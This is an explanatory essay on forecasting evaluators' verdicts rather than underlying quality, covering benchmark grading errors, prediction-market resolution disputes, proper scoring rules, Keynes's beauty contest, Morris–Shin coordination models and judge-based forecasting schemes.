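# Forecasting other people's judgments instead of facts about the world

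## Verdicts, quality and the gap between them

Whether a grader will mark an answer correct is a question about the grader, and it differs from whether the answer is correct. The two questions usually have the same answer, and people confuse them without noticing. But someone who earns money by predicting the mark has good reason to study the grader, including the grader's mistakes.

Many forecasts predict people's judgments. Traders in financial markets guess what other traders will pay. Some forecasting platforms ask people to predict what one named judge will conclude. AI companies train programs called reward models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and public leaderboards rank AI systems by visitors' votes. But the people who use these forecasts mostly want to know what the company is worth, whether the argument holds up, or which AI system gives right answers. How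 useful a forecast is to them depends on how closely the judgment matches the quality of the thing judged.

Even in physics, a verdict can fail to match the quality of an answer. In one problem, three identical balls lie touching on a smooth table with a rope round them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The answer key had (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, so the two are equal. But the grading program compared how the expressions were written, and it gave the model zero.

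In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck apparent failures on six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The physicists traced 194 of 308 errors to a defective question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by the model had failed, so the figures describe apparent failures and not the benchmarks as a whole. On one benchmark, PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% after the team changed the grader and dropped the defective questions.

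*Quality* means whatever the person asking cares about, such as correctness in a physics answer, usefulness in a piece of advice, or true value in a share. A *verdict* is an evaluator's judgment of an item, given as a vote, rating, ruling or price, and a favourable verdict is *approval*. A forecast of the verdict is separate from both. The rope answer had high quality but received a verdict of zero, and anyone who knew how the grading program usually scored answers could have forecast that zero with confidence. A forecaster can therefore predict every verdict correctly even when the verdicts are poor measures of quality, and better forecasting does not improve them.

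Measuring that second distance requires *ground truth*, a record of the facts that does not depend on the evaluator whose verdict is at issue. The same record can therefore be ground truth for one evaluator but not for another. The physicists' marks are also fallible human judgments, but they can serve as ground truth for the grading program because the physicists worked from the physics rather than accepting the program's marks unchecked.

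### What the verdict stands for

A verdict can create a fact, report a fact that somebody can check later, or report a fact that nobody will check. The kind of verdict determines whether a gap between verdict and quality can exist and how much it matters to the forecaster.

Prizes and court rulings create facts. When a jury gives a literary prize to a novel, that novel has won, and there is no deeper fact about who "really" won. Forecasting the jury's decision is therefore the same as forecasting the winner. In the classic version of this issue, Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. For prizes the second option is right, since the novel is the winner because the jury chose it. The same is true of the newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, where readers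 win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

The jury's decision alone settles which novel will win a prize, but the question of which novel on the list is best may well have an answer that doesn't depend on the jury. A reader who treats a forecast of the winner as an answer to the second question overlooks the possibility that the jury won't choose the best novel. Similarly, a court's ruling can make a defendant legally liable, but it doesn't change whether the defendant did what was alleged.

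On Polymarket, a prediction market website where people bet on events, somebody proposes an outcome when a market ends. According to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), the proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period, and a challenge can send the decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, where large holders can sway the result. The final ruling determines who gets paid. It also reports whether the event took place, which does not depend on any vote.

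In 2026 a verdict on Polymarket differed from what had happened. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. A regulatory filing showed that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but the company did not file it until 1 June. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), the proposed outcome was "No" and remained "No" after a dispute, although the market's wording referred to the date of the sale, not its announcement. Polymarket held that nothing had confirmed the sale within the market's time frame and that later confirmation did not count. Two traders sued, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported in July. Whatever a court decides about the contract,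 a trader who correctly predicted the sale stood to lose money unless they also predicted the ruling and bet on "No".

Protos describes another market that went wrong, on whether the US government's cost-cutting office, DOGE, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. Under the rules, the answer depended on the figure on a particular website. The website showed more than $3 billion, but that figure was based on false claims by DOGE, so the voters had to choose between applying the rules literally and going by the facts. The figure was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one people care about. A market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship had no correct verdict available. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, but the market allowed only one outcome to count as true.

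It is hard to say how common such cases are. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's rulings from blockchain records and counts 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about one in a hundred. The error rate could be different, because a wrong proposal can go unchallenged and a right one can be challenged by somebody who stands to lose. The paper defines a final ruling as one that the ordinary challenge route can no longer change, and adds that this is "not a claim about metaphysical truth". The same records contain 1,549 official clarifications of market rules. Most of those that could be matched to a request for a ruling came after the request was made but before anybody had proposed an outcome. A trader therefore has to forecast the event, the voters and possibly the final wording of the question.

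Anyone could read the Strategy filing, but for a large class of verdicts nobody will ever check the facts. A person asks an AI system for career advice, reads two replies and votes for one, and no one finds out ten years later which advice was better. A rater (someone a company pays or invites to judge AI outputs) prefers one summary of a long report to another without reading the report. Both cases have a correct answer, which a researcher with enough time and money might establish. Since no one does, the verdict becomes the only record, and people begin to treat it as fact.

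Benchmark answer keys ought to be easy to check, but often nobody checks them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after release, and that newer benchmarks copy older ones along with their errors. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions from many disciplines, gave their expert reviewers only a few minutes per question and did not require a full accuracy check. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ansari and colleagues audited the physics questions and discarded 86 of the 202 they started with. Whether an answer key gets checked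 therefore depends partly on budget, and a later audit can still supply the missing check.

Errors in an answer key can also expose a system that has learnt the verdicts instead of the facts. A system that has learnt the facts should disagree with the key wherever the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one leading reward model agreed with the wrong label on 78% of items with detected labelling errors, against 38% for its peers. The most likely explanations are that the test items had got into its training data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to that benchmark. In either case, its benchmark score overstated its ability.

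### Paying for an honest forecast

Whatever the target, the standard tool for getting a forecaster's real opinion is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who reports a probability p receives a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

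The penalty becomes a payment if the forecaster earns 100 × [1 − (p − y)²]. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses these payments in an example where an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. If the analyst reports 0.75, the payment is 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 would earn 75 either way, so the analyst expects to earn 6.25 more by reporting honestly.

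The general reason takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster's true belief is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot control it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic rule also has this property. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. They also warn that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

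The guarantee also assumes that forecasters care only about the average payment. A sufficiently cautious analyst who believes 0.75 might report 0.5, preferring a certain payment of 75 to a gamble between 93.75 and 43.75. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* uses this example to make the same point.

The algebra is the same whatever y records. Brier had weather forecasts in mind, where neither the forecaster nor anyone marking the forecast affects the outcome. But suppose y records whether a grader accepts an answer, and the analyst is 95% sure the answer is correct but, knowing the grader, only 75% sure it will be accepted. A report of 0.75 still earns 81.25 on average. A report of 0.95, the analyst's honest view of the answer, earns 99.75 if the grader accepts the answer and 9.75 if not, for an average of 77.25. The analyst therefore loses an average of 4 points by reporting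 confidence in the answer instead of in its acceptance. The scoring rule is working as designed, because it rewards sincere forecasts of y, and y here is the grader's verdict.

### Turning choices into scores

Many evaluators never give a mark at all. They look at two items and pick one. The *Bradley–Terry model* converts a pile of such choices into a single score for each item. Give every item i a positive strength s_i. The chance that i beats j is then

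P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

In practice analysts use the formula backwards, looking for the strengths that would make the record of wins and losses most likely.

Chess ratings put the same formula on a logarithmic scale. If R_i and R_j are the ratings,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

A lead of 400 points makes the power of ten equal to 1/10, so the chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. Only differences matter, so adding 500 to everybody's rating wouldn't change any prediction. Leads also add up, so if A is 400 points ahead of B, and B is 400 ahead of C, the model puts A's odds of beating C at a hundred to one, even if the two have never met. That is a strong assumption, because it places all the items on one line. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to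 A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

The rules of chess determine who wins, but when people compare two answers from AI systems, the answer they vote for wins. A score built from these votes therefore measures a system's ability to win votes.

One derivation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater perceives each item's score with a random error, fresh each time, and picks whichever item seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of picking each item is exactly what the model predicts. With enough votes the random errors average out, but any taste that all the raters share remains part of the score.

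### A model of shared bias and individual noise

That observation fits into a very simple model:

verdict = quality + shared bias + individual noise.

Quality is a property of the item. Shared bias is anything about the item that moves all the raters in the same direction for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone or an unusual notation that none of them recognise. Individual noise affects only one rater on one occasion, such as a misread line or a bad mood. Suppose that the three are independent, and that each has a mean of zero across items and a standard deviation of 1. The sizes are arbitrary, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

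For a single rater, the verdict has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, because the variances of independent quantities add. Its covariance with quality is 1, because quality is the only term they share. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Averaging the verdicts of n raters shrinks the variance of the noise to 1/n but leaves the variance of the bias at 1, since every rater has the same bias. The correlation between the average verdict and quality is then 1/√(2 + 1/n). Five raters bring it to 0.67, which is three quarters of the possible improvement over a single rater, and a hundred bring it to just over 0.70. However many raters with the same bias are added, it can't exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Halving the standard deviation of the shared bias would raise this limit to 0.89, and doubling it would lower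 the limit to 0.45.

Agreement among raters doesn't reveal the problem either. Two raters' verdicts reflect the same quality and the same bias, so the correlation between them is 2/3, or 0.67, while each rater's verdicts correlate with quality at only 0.58. A company that checks its raters against one another will therefore overestimate how well they judge quality.

Selecting the answer with the highest verdict favors bias as well as quality. Suppose somebody has ten candidate answers, gets an average verdict on each from a very large number of raters, and keeps the answer with the highest. If quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, then the average verdict, which is their sum, has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's verdict is on average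 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 higher than a typical answer's. Quality and bias contribute equally to the spread of verdicts, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, or 1.09.

Choosing by verdict achieves about 71% of the 1.54 gain that somebody would get if they could see quality directly, which is far better than choosing at random. But somebody who takes the verdict at face value will expect twice the improvement they get. This shortfall grows with the number of candidates. When there are a hundred, the one with the best verdict gains 3.55 in verdict and 1.77 in quality. Quality keeps rising with more selection here, so this form of the model cannot explain the fall in quality that researchers have found under strong optimisation.

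The assumption that most needs questioning is that bias and quality are independent. They may rise together, as when raters like long answers and long answers tend to be better. They may also move in opposite directions, as when raters like confident answers in a field where the best answers admit doubt. Let r be the correlation between bias and quality, and keep both standard deviations at 1. The variance of the average verdict becomes 2 + 2r and its covariance with quality becomes 1 + r, so the correlation between verdict and quality is √((1 + r)/2), which increases with r. The covariance is still half the variance, so quality still rises by half as much as the verdict.

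But if bias runs against quality and varies enough to outweigh it, worse options tend to get higher average verdicts, and picking the favourite is worse than picking at random. The last row of the table shows such a case.

| Shared bias | Correlation of average verdict with quality | Best of ten: gain in verdict | Best of ten: gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of quality, standard deviation 1 | 0.71 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
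| r = 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.87 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| r = −0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| r = −0.75, standard deviation 2 | −0.35 | 2.18 | −0.54 |

The first and last rows have the same gain in verdict, so someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether the selection had improved the answers or made them worse. Telling these cases apart requires ground truth on at least some of the items.

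### Measuring the gap

Researchers who do have some ground truth report the gap in several ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Correlation measures whether better items tend to get better verdicts. It doesn't detect general leniency, because a grader who adds ten points to every mark leaves the correlation unchanged.

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, so it does rise when evaluators are lenient. In the model with independent bias, an item counts as bad if its quality is below average and as accepted if its verdict is above average. A single rater then accepts 30% of the bad items, and an unlimited crowd still accepts 25%. The rate also has a limitation: it ignores good answers that evaluators reject, so the grader that rejected the rope answer could have had a false positive rate of zero.

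For selection and training, the natural measure is the gain in approval minus the gain in quality, which was 2.18 − 1.09 = 1.09 for the best of ten. Both gains must be on the same scale, so a common approach is to compare the rise in the share of answers that evaluators accept with the rise in the share that are correct.

Errors in a leaderboard are best measured by changes in rank, because readers mostly want to know who is ahead. A grader that takes twenty points off every score doesn't change the order, but a much smaller error can reverse it if it affects some scores more than others. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the model with independent bias, ranking by the average verdict of a very large crowd puts three in four pairs in the right order of quality, which gives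 a tau of 0.5. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses tau to compare the rankings of 103 image-recognition models before and after corrections to the labels of their test images. The AI judges that supplied some of the corrections missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so the true change in rank is probably larger than the measured one.

Corrections can change the order of even a short ranking. On PHYBench, the benchmark with the rope problem, Ansari and colleagues first scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 26.5%. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol was first with 90.2%, followed by Gemini with 89.9% and Claude with 87.6%. The top two are too close to name a winner on 87 questions, but the corrections removed GPT-5.6-Sol's twenty-point deficit. Most of the errors the physicists found on that benchmark were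 the grader's.

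## Markets that price other people's opinions

Nobody can check a share price against the facts on the day of a trade, because the profits that would show what the share was worth lie years ahead. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes wrote that what anyone knows about the yield of a railway or a copper mine ten years from now "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". Investors still price such companies every day. Keynes thought they manage this by treating the current price as correct and assuming that only news will change it. An investor who can sell next month needs to know only what buyers will pay then, not what the railway will earn in ten years.

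Keynes describes an investor who can buy a share for 25. The investor believes its future earnings justify a price of 30, but also that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Keynes says it would not be sensible to buy. If both beliefs are right, the investor gains 5 by keeping the share but loses 5 by selling it after three months, even though the investor's opinion of the company is the same in both cases. Keynes concludes that professional investors spend most of their skill on predicting other investors, and he blames the way the market is organised, not the professionals' judgment.

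In Keynes's newspaper contest, readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A reader's own taste is useful only as a clue to other people's. But the other readers are reasoning in the same way, so a competitor has to go beyond judging which faces most people find prettiest and work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree and added that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

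Unlike a photograph, a share may eventually pay its owner something. Keynes used the word *speculation* for forecasting the psychology of the market and *enterprise* for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life. He thought that speculation does not always outweigh enterprise, but that the danger of this grows as shares become easier to trade, and that speculation's influence in New York was already enormous.

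Keynes also considered the objection that a patient investor who ignores the game and buys good companies cheaply should make a fortune from the people playing it. He accepted that such investors exist, and that it matters a great deal to a market whether they predominate, but he thought they had the harder job. Prices can move against them for years, so they need more money in reserve and can't safely borrow much. Many also work for boards and committees, which will think them rash even when they succeed. Keynes wrote that for them "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He based all this on watching markets, and the chapter has no measurements of how far prices depart from value.

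### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A simple game shows how people guess at one another's guesses. Everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Even if everyone wrote 100, the target would be only 66.7, so there is no point in guessing higher. If nobody goes above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4, and if everyone realises that, it can't be above 29.6. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Everyone writing zero is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

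Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four sessions. Each group played four rounds for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round and saw everybody's numbers after each round. In the first round, nobody chose 0 and the average was 36.7, which put the target at about 24.5. A player who chose the equilibrium, 0, would have missed the target by more than a player who chose 48.

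Nagel explained the choices by how many steps of reasoning people took. A player who doesn't think about the others might pick 50, the middle of the range. A player who takes one step assumes the others will average 50 and picks two-thirds of that, or 33. A player who takes two steps expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22, and a third step gives 15. Almost half of the first-round choices were close to 33 or 22. Across all the versions Nagel tried, which also included half and four-thirds of the average, only 6% to 10% of players took three or more steps. The best choice was therefore about two steps down, and a player who reasoned further would have missed the prize.

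The four groups' averages fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the fourth. They fell because each round began from a lower starting point, and the players don't seem to have been reasoning more deeply. Two steps of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, remained the most common choice throughout.

In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average guess, the only thing to know is what the other players will do. Keynes's contest is the version where the target is the average itself, so any number wins if everybody picks it. Nagel avoided that version because it can't show how many steps of reasoning a player has taken. Share prices are harder to analyse than either game, because traders care about one another's opinions and also have some information about the company.

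### Why public information gets too much weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, put both motives into one model. Each player chooses a number a_i and wants it to be close to the truth, θ, and also close to the numbers that other players choose. The payoff is

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄),

where L_i is the player's average squared distance from everyone else's number, and L̄ is the average of L_i across all players. The coordination weight r lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much agreement matters. Subtracting L̄ means that whatever one player gains by being close to the crowd, the others lose. Each player does best by choosing

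a_i = (1 − r) × (expected truth) + r × (expected average choice).

Players have two clues. One is public, such as a central bank's announcement, and everybody knows that everybody has seen it. The other is private, such as a player's own research. The *precision* of a clue is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Call the public clue's precision α and the private clue's β. Somebody who cared only about the truth would give the public clue a weight of α/(α + β). In the model's only equilibrium, the weight is instead

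α / (α + (1 − r)β).

If the clues are equally precise and r = ½, the public clue gets a weight of two-thirds. Someone interested only in the truth would give it a weight of one-half.

The public clue gets extra weight because it is also evidence of what other people think. Suppose an announcement puts the value of a company at 100, and an analyst's own equally precise research puts it at 130. The analyst's best estimate is 115. But the other analysts have also seen the 100, and their private research should centre on the true value, which this analyst puts at 115. Their estimates should therefore average 107.5, halfway between 100 and 115. By the same reasoning, the analyst's estimate of what the others think the others think is 103.75. Each further step halves the influence of the private research. The equilibrium choice combines all these steps. If r is the weight analysts put on matching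 each other rather than on being accurate, the analyst chooses 110 when r = ½ and 102.7 when r = 0.9, where the private research has little effect.

Each player makes the best choice available given what the others are doing, but the average choice is a less accurate estimate of the truth than the average of their honest estimates would be. The error in the public clue survives averaging, like the shared bias in the simple model of verdicts, but here the players choose to give that clue extra weight. Suppose each clue has an error variance of 1 and there are very many players. If they reported their honest estimates, the average would have a mean squared error of 0.25. In the equilibrium with r = ½, it is 0.44.

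Morris and Shin concluded that publishing more information can do harm. Suppose r = ¾ and players have only their private clues, so that each player's choice has a mean squared error of 1. Now add a public clue that is one-eighth as precise. The players give it a weight of one-third, far more than its precision warrants, and their mean squared error rises to 1.33. But whatever the value of r, a public clue at least as precise as each private one leaves players closer to the truth than no public clue. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply that reuses the original title, argued that the model supports transparency. The extra weight on public information is more general than the harm. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found it across a broad class of economic models in which people do better by matching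 one another.

Real players may not reach this equilibrium. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) used the Morris–Shin model to test whether counting steps of reasoning, as Nagel did, predicts people's choices. The method worked well when everyone had the same information and agreement mattered a lot, but much less well when players had private information or less reason to agree. Nagel's two steps may therefore be a poor guide to markets where traders know different things.

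### Prices that depend on resale

Morris and Shin assume that people want to agree. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, get a similar effect from trading alone. In their model, a share makes a single payment, θ, at the end. Each trader buys in one period and has to sell to a newcomer in the next, so only the last buyers receive the payment, and everyone else cares about the resale price.

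Leaving aside random changes in supply, the price on the last trading date is the traders' average estimate of θ. The price one date earlier is their average estimate of that last price, and so on back to the first date. For one person, these extra layers make no difference, because what I expect to believe tomorrow, on average, is what I believe today. This isn't true of the average belief of many people who know different things. Each layer moves the price closer to the public information, just as the analyst's answer moved from 115 to 107.5.

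Suppose the public information again points to 100 but the share will pay 130, private research is as precise as the public information, and traders learn nothing from the price. Their average estimate of the payment is 115 on every date. The price averages 115 on the last trading date, 107.5 on the date before and 103.75 on the date before that. A poll of traders on that earliest date would be a better guide to the share's value than its price. The average trader thinks the share is worth 115 but expects to resell it for only 103.75, so has no reason to bid more.

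This example is an extreme case, which the model approaches as traders become very averse to risk. Normally traders learn from prices, and the gap is smaller. But Allen and colleagues prove that until the last trading date, the price is on average further from the true value than the traders' average estimate is. The price drifts towards the true value in steps. Real share prices also tend to keep moving in the same direction for up to a year, which fits the model, although other theories predict this too.

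In the model, arbitrage works when traders hardly mind risk or have very precise private information, because they then trade so heavily on what they know that the price reveals the true value. It also works better when traders can wait. In a version with two trading dates where the same traders stay until the payment and supply is very noisy, the price in the example would average 115 on both dates, so the gap comes from having to sell early. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Allen and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that the difference between short-lived and long-lived traders may not be very large.

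### What happens in laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the dividends, so prices can be compared with a known value. Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles sans Dividend Anchors*, tested how having to sell early affects prices. In some sessions, investors held a security until it matured and collected its dividends, and prices converged to the value of those dividends. In others, investors left the market before the security matured and received its price instead of dividends, and prices had no predictable level or path.

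Investors who had to leave early also seem to have reasoned differently from those who knew the final payment. Knowing the final payment lets investors work backwards. If the security will pay 100 tomorrow, it is worth about 100 today, so it should have been worth about 100 yesterday too. But each step back relies on the next buyer reasoning in the same way. In *Stock Market as a 'Beauty Contest'*, an earlier version of the study from 2002, Hirota and Sunder write that the standard theory needs investors to have rational expectations and form beliefs about one another's beliefs, the security to mature in finite time, and all of this to be common knowledge among the investors. Investors who had to leave early tended to work forwards instead, which gave them no way to base the price on the dividends. Hirota and Sunder report that this also made it hard to predict how efficiently the market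 would allocate securities and how unequal the investors' wealth would be.

Later experiments support the same explanation. *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared investors who collected dividends with speculators who could profit only by reselling. When only speculators traded, prices were more volatile and further from the value of the dividends. The same four researchers also ran markets where each generation of traders sells to the next, much as in Allen and colleagues' model. According to a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, prices stayed close to value when traders had long horizons and departed from it significantly as the horizons shrank.

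In *learning-to-forecast* experiments, participants only predict next period's price, and a computer turns their predictions into trades. The average prediction largely determines today's price, and participants earn more the closer their predictions are to the actual price. Suppose a share is expected to pay a dividend of 3 each period forever and the interest rate is 5%, so its value is 3/0.05 = 60. Today's price is the average forecast plus the dividend, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 80, today's price is 83/1.05, or about 79.

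If the forecasts stay at 80, the price stays within about 1 of 80, and the forecasters do very well even though the share is worth only 60. A participant who knew the true value and forecast 60 would be wrong by 19 every time and would earn less than the rest. In experiments of this kind, many groups settle on a shared way of predicting, and the price oscillates or forms bubbles instead of converging to the true value. In some later experiments, including versions where participants also traded, bubbles reached about three times the true value.

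Longer horizons weaken this feedback. If people forecast the price 20 periods ahead, the dividends in between account for most of today's price. A shared forecast of 80 then gives a price of about 67.5 instead of 79. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, published by the Bank of Canada, reports an experiment in which short horizons encouraged prices to depart from value, while a modest share of long-horizon traders was enough to stabilise them. So Keynes's patient investors may not need to be in the majority.

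A known final date does less on its own to prevent bubbles, which are common in laboratory markets even when everyone knows when trading will end. Experimenters have reduced or eliminated some of these bubbles by drawing traders' attention to the true value in the first period. Prices can also be low. *Experimental Asset Markets with An Indefinite Horizon* (Duffy, Jiang and Xie, 2019) studied assets with no fixed end date, which traded on average more than 40% below the value that a trader indifferent to risk would put on them. Some of that discount may be reasonable compensation for bearing risk, so we can't count all of it as error.

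### Paying for truth and agreement together

Some companies have set up markets with no dividend. General Electric used one to choose which research ideas to fund. *The Design of Idea Markets* (Ottaviani, 2009) explains that a committee of experts screened the ideas and employees then traded them like shares. The idea with the highest price won the research budget, and the traders with the most valuable portfolios at closing prices won small prizes. The prizes didn't depend on whether an idea later made money. Prediction markets that pay out on their own participants' forecasts have the same problem, because their payouts don't depend on what actually happens.

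Ottaviani calls this a textbook case of a pure beauty contest. An idea will have a high price if traders expect it to, perhaps only because it sounds cool, even if other ideas are much better. Employees could also trade their own ideas, and they pushed up the prices to improve their chances of funding. In a rival system, Nosco's Idea Exchange, people couldn't buy their own ideas, and the top ten ideas received serious consideration instead of the first being funded automatically.

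As a remedy, Ottaviani proposed adding a "grain of truth" by making at least part of the payment depend on how well the chosen idea performs, even if the measure of performance is very noisy. *Modeling Idea Markets* (Marinovic, Sørensen and Ottaviani, 2011) adapts the Morris–Shin model to study such mixed payments. With some probability, the organiser learns the idea's true value and pays people for being close to it. Otherwise, it pays them for being close to the average prediction. If both payments fall with the square of the distance, the probability of paying for the truth replaces 1 − r in the earlier formula. The table gives the results for a very large number of participants whose public and private clues each have an error variance of 1.

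| Probability of paying for the truth | Weight on public clue | Mean squared error of average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0% | Undetermined | Undetermined |

When the probability of paying for the truth is zero, any prediction will do as long as everybody makes it. Even a small probability rules out these arbitrary answers, but it doesn't bring in much of participants' private knowledge. At 10%, the average prediction is only a little better than the public clue alone, which has a mean squared error of 1. A company that wants its employees' private knowledge has to pay for the truth much more often than 10% of the time.

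Even then, markets may give public information too much weight. *"Hidden Profiles" in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2017) models company prediction markets and finds that, for this reason, more precise public information doesn't always make them more accurate.

Many research ideas take years to make money, and those a company turns down never get the chance. When profit can't be measured, Ottaviani suggests paying traders partly according to an independent ranking by the expert review panel. That would tie prices to something outside the market, but traders might then try to guess which ideas the panel will like instead of which will make money.

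## Forecasting what one trusted judge will say

Some forecasting schemes ask people to predict an expert's judgment, although traders who guess what an expert panel will like are a nuisance in an idea market. The organiser chooses a judge whose conclusions people trust but who has no time to study every question. Forecasters predict what the judge would conclude on each question. The judge then studies a few questions picked at random, and the organiser pays forecasters according to how well they predicted the judge's answers. The organiser uses the forecasts in place of the judge's conclusions on all the other questions.

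Ozzie Gooen, who worked on the forecasting platform Foretold, has called this a prediction-augmented evaluation system. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described much the same arrangement in November 2024 and called it "distilled human judgement". *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, from the blockchain dispute-resolution project Kleros, explains why a person might be a better target than a statistic. If decisions depend on a number such as GDP, people will find ways to raise the number, but a judge can recognise a good result without having written down a definition of "good" beforehand.

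### Why a few random checks are enough

Suppose a reviewer takes four hours to decide whether a research paper is sound, and a funder wants to know this for 100 papers. Reviewing them all would take 400 hours. If forecasters predict all 100 decisions and the reviewer reads only ten of the papers, the reviewer spends 40 hours.

The forecasters don't know which ten papers will count, so they have a reason to be honest about all of them. Under a proper scoring rule such as Brier's, lowering the chance that the reviewer reads a paper shrinks the expected penalty for every possible forecast by the same proportion. The honest forecast therefore still has the lowest expected penalty, even if the reviewer reads only one paper in a hundred.

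A small π weakens the incentive to work hard. If a careful forecast earns $10 more than a careless one whenever the reviewer reads the paper, it earns only $1 more on average when the reviewer reads one paper in ten. To restore the incentive, the organiser has to pay ten times as much for each paper the reviewer reads. The prize money therefore grows with the number of papers forecast, even if the reviewer does no extra work. The payments also depend more on luck, which may put off cautious forecasters.

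Random selection also shows how far to trust the remaining forecasts, because the errors on ten random papers are a fair sample of the errors on the other 90. This isn't true if the reviewer reads the ten papers with the highest forecasts.

The funder can also use the saved time to get better verdicts. With 400 hours for ten papers, the reviewer could spend 40 hours on each, and forecasters would be predicting a much more careful judgment. Their forecasts might be a better guide to quality than the judge's own verdicts, because forecasters can't foresee the judge's individual noise and a good forecast leaves it out. In the simple model of verdicts, leaving it out could raise the correlation with quality from 0.58 to as much as 0.71. Forecasters would still reproduce all of the judge's lasting biases, because the organiser pays them to predict the judge's verdicts.

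Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that the judge needs only about as much information as the forecasters had. Further research might move the verdict up or down, but well-calibrated forecasters can't tell which, so their average forecast stays the same and the research only makes their payment riskier. On this view, the judge's main job is to check that the forecasters are calibrated. But forecasters may share a mistake, and a judge who reads only the same sources is likely to repeat it and so confirm their error.

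### The Foretold experiment

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) reports an early test of the procedure. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking a few of a book's claims to decide how far to trust the rest. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and spent three minutes on each making a starting estimate. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

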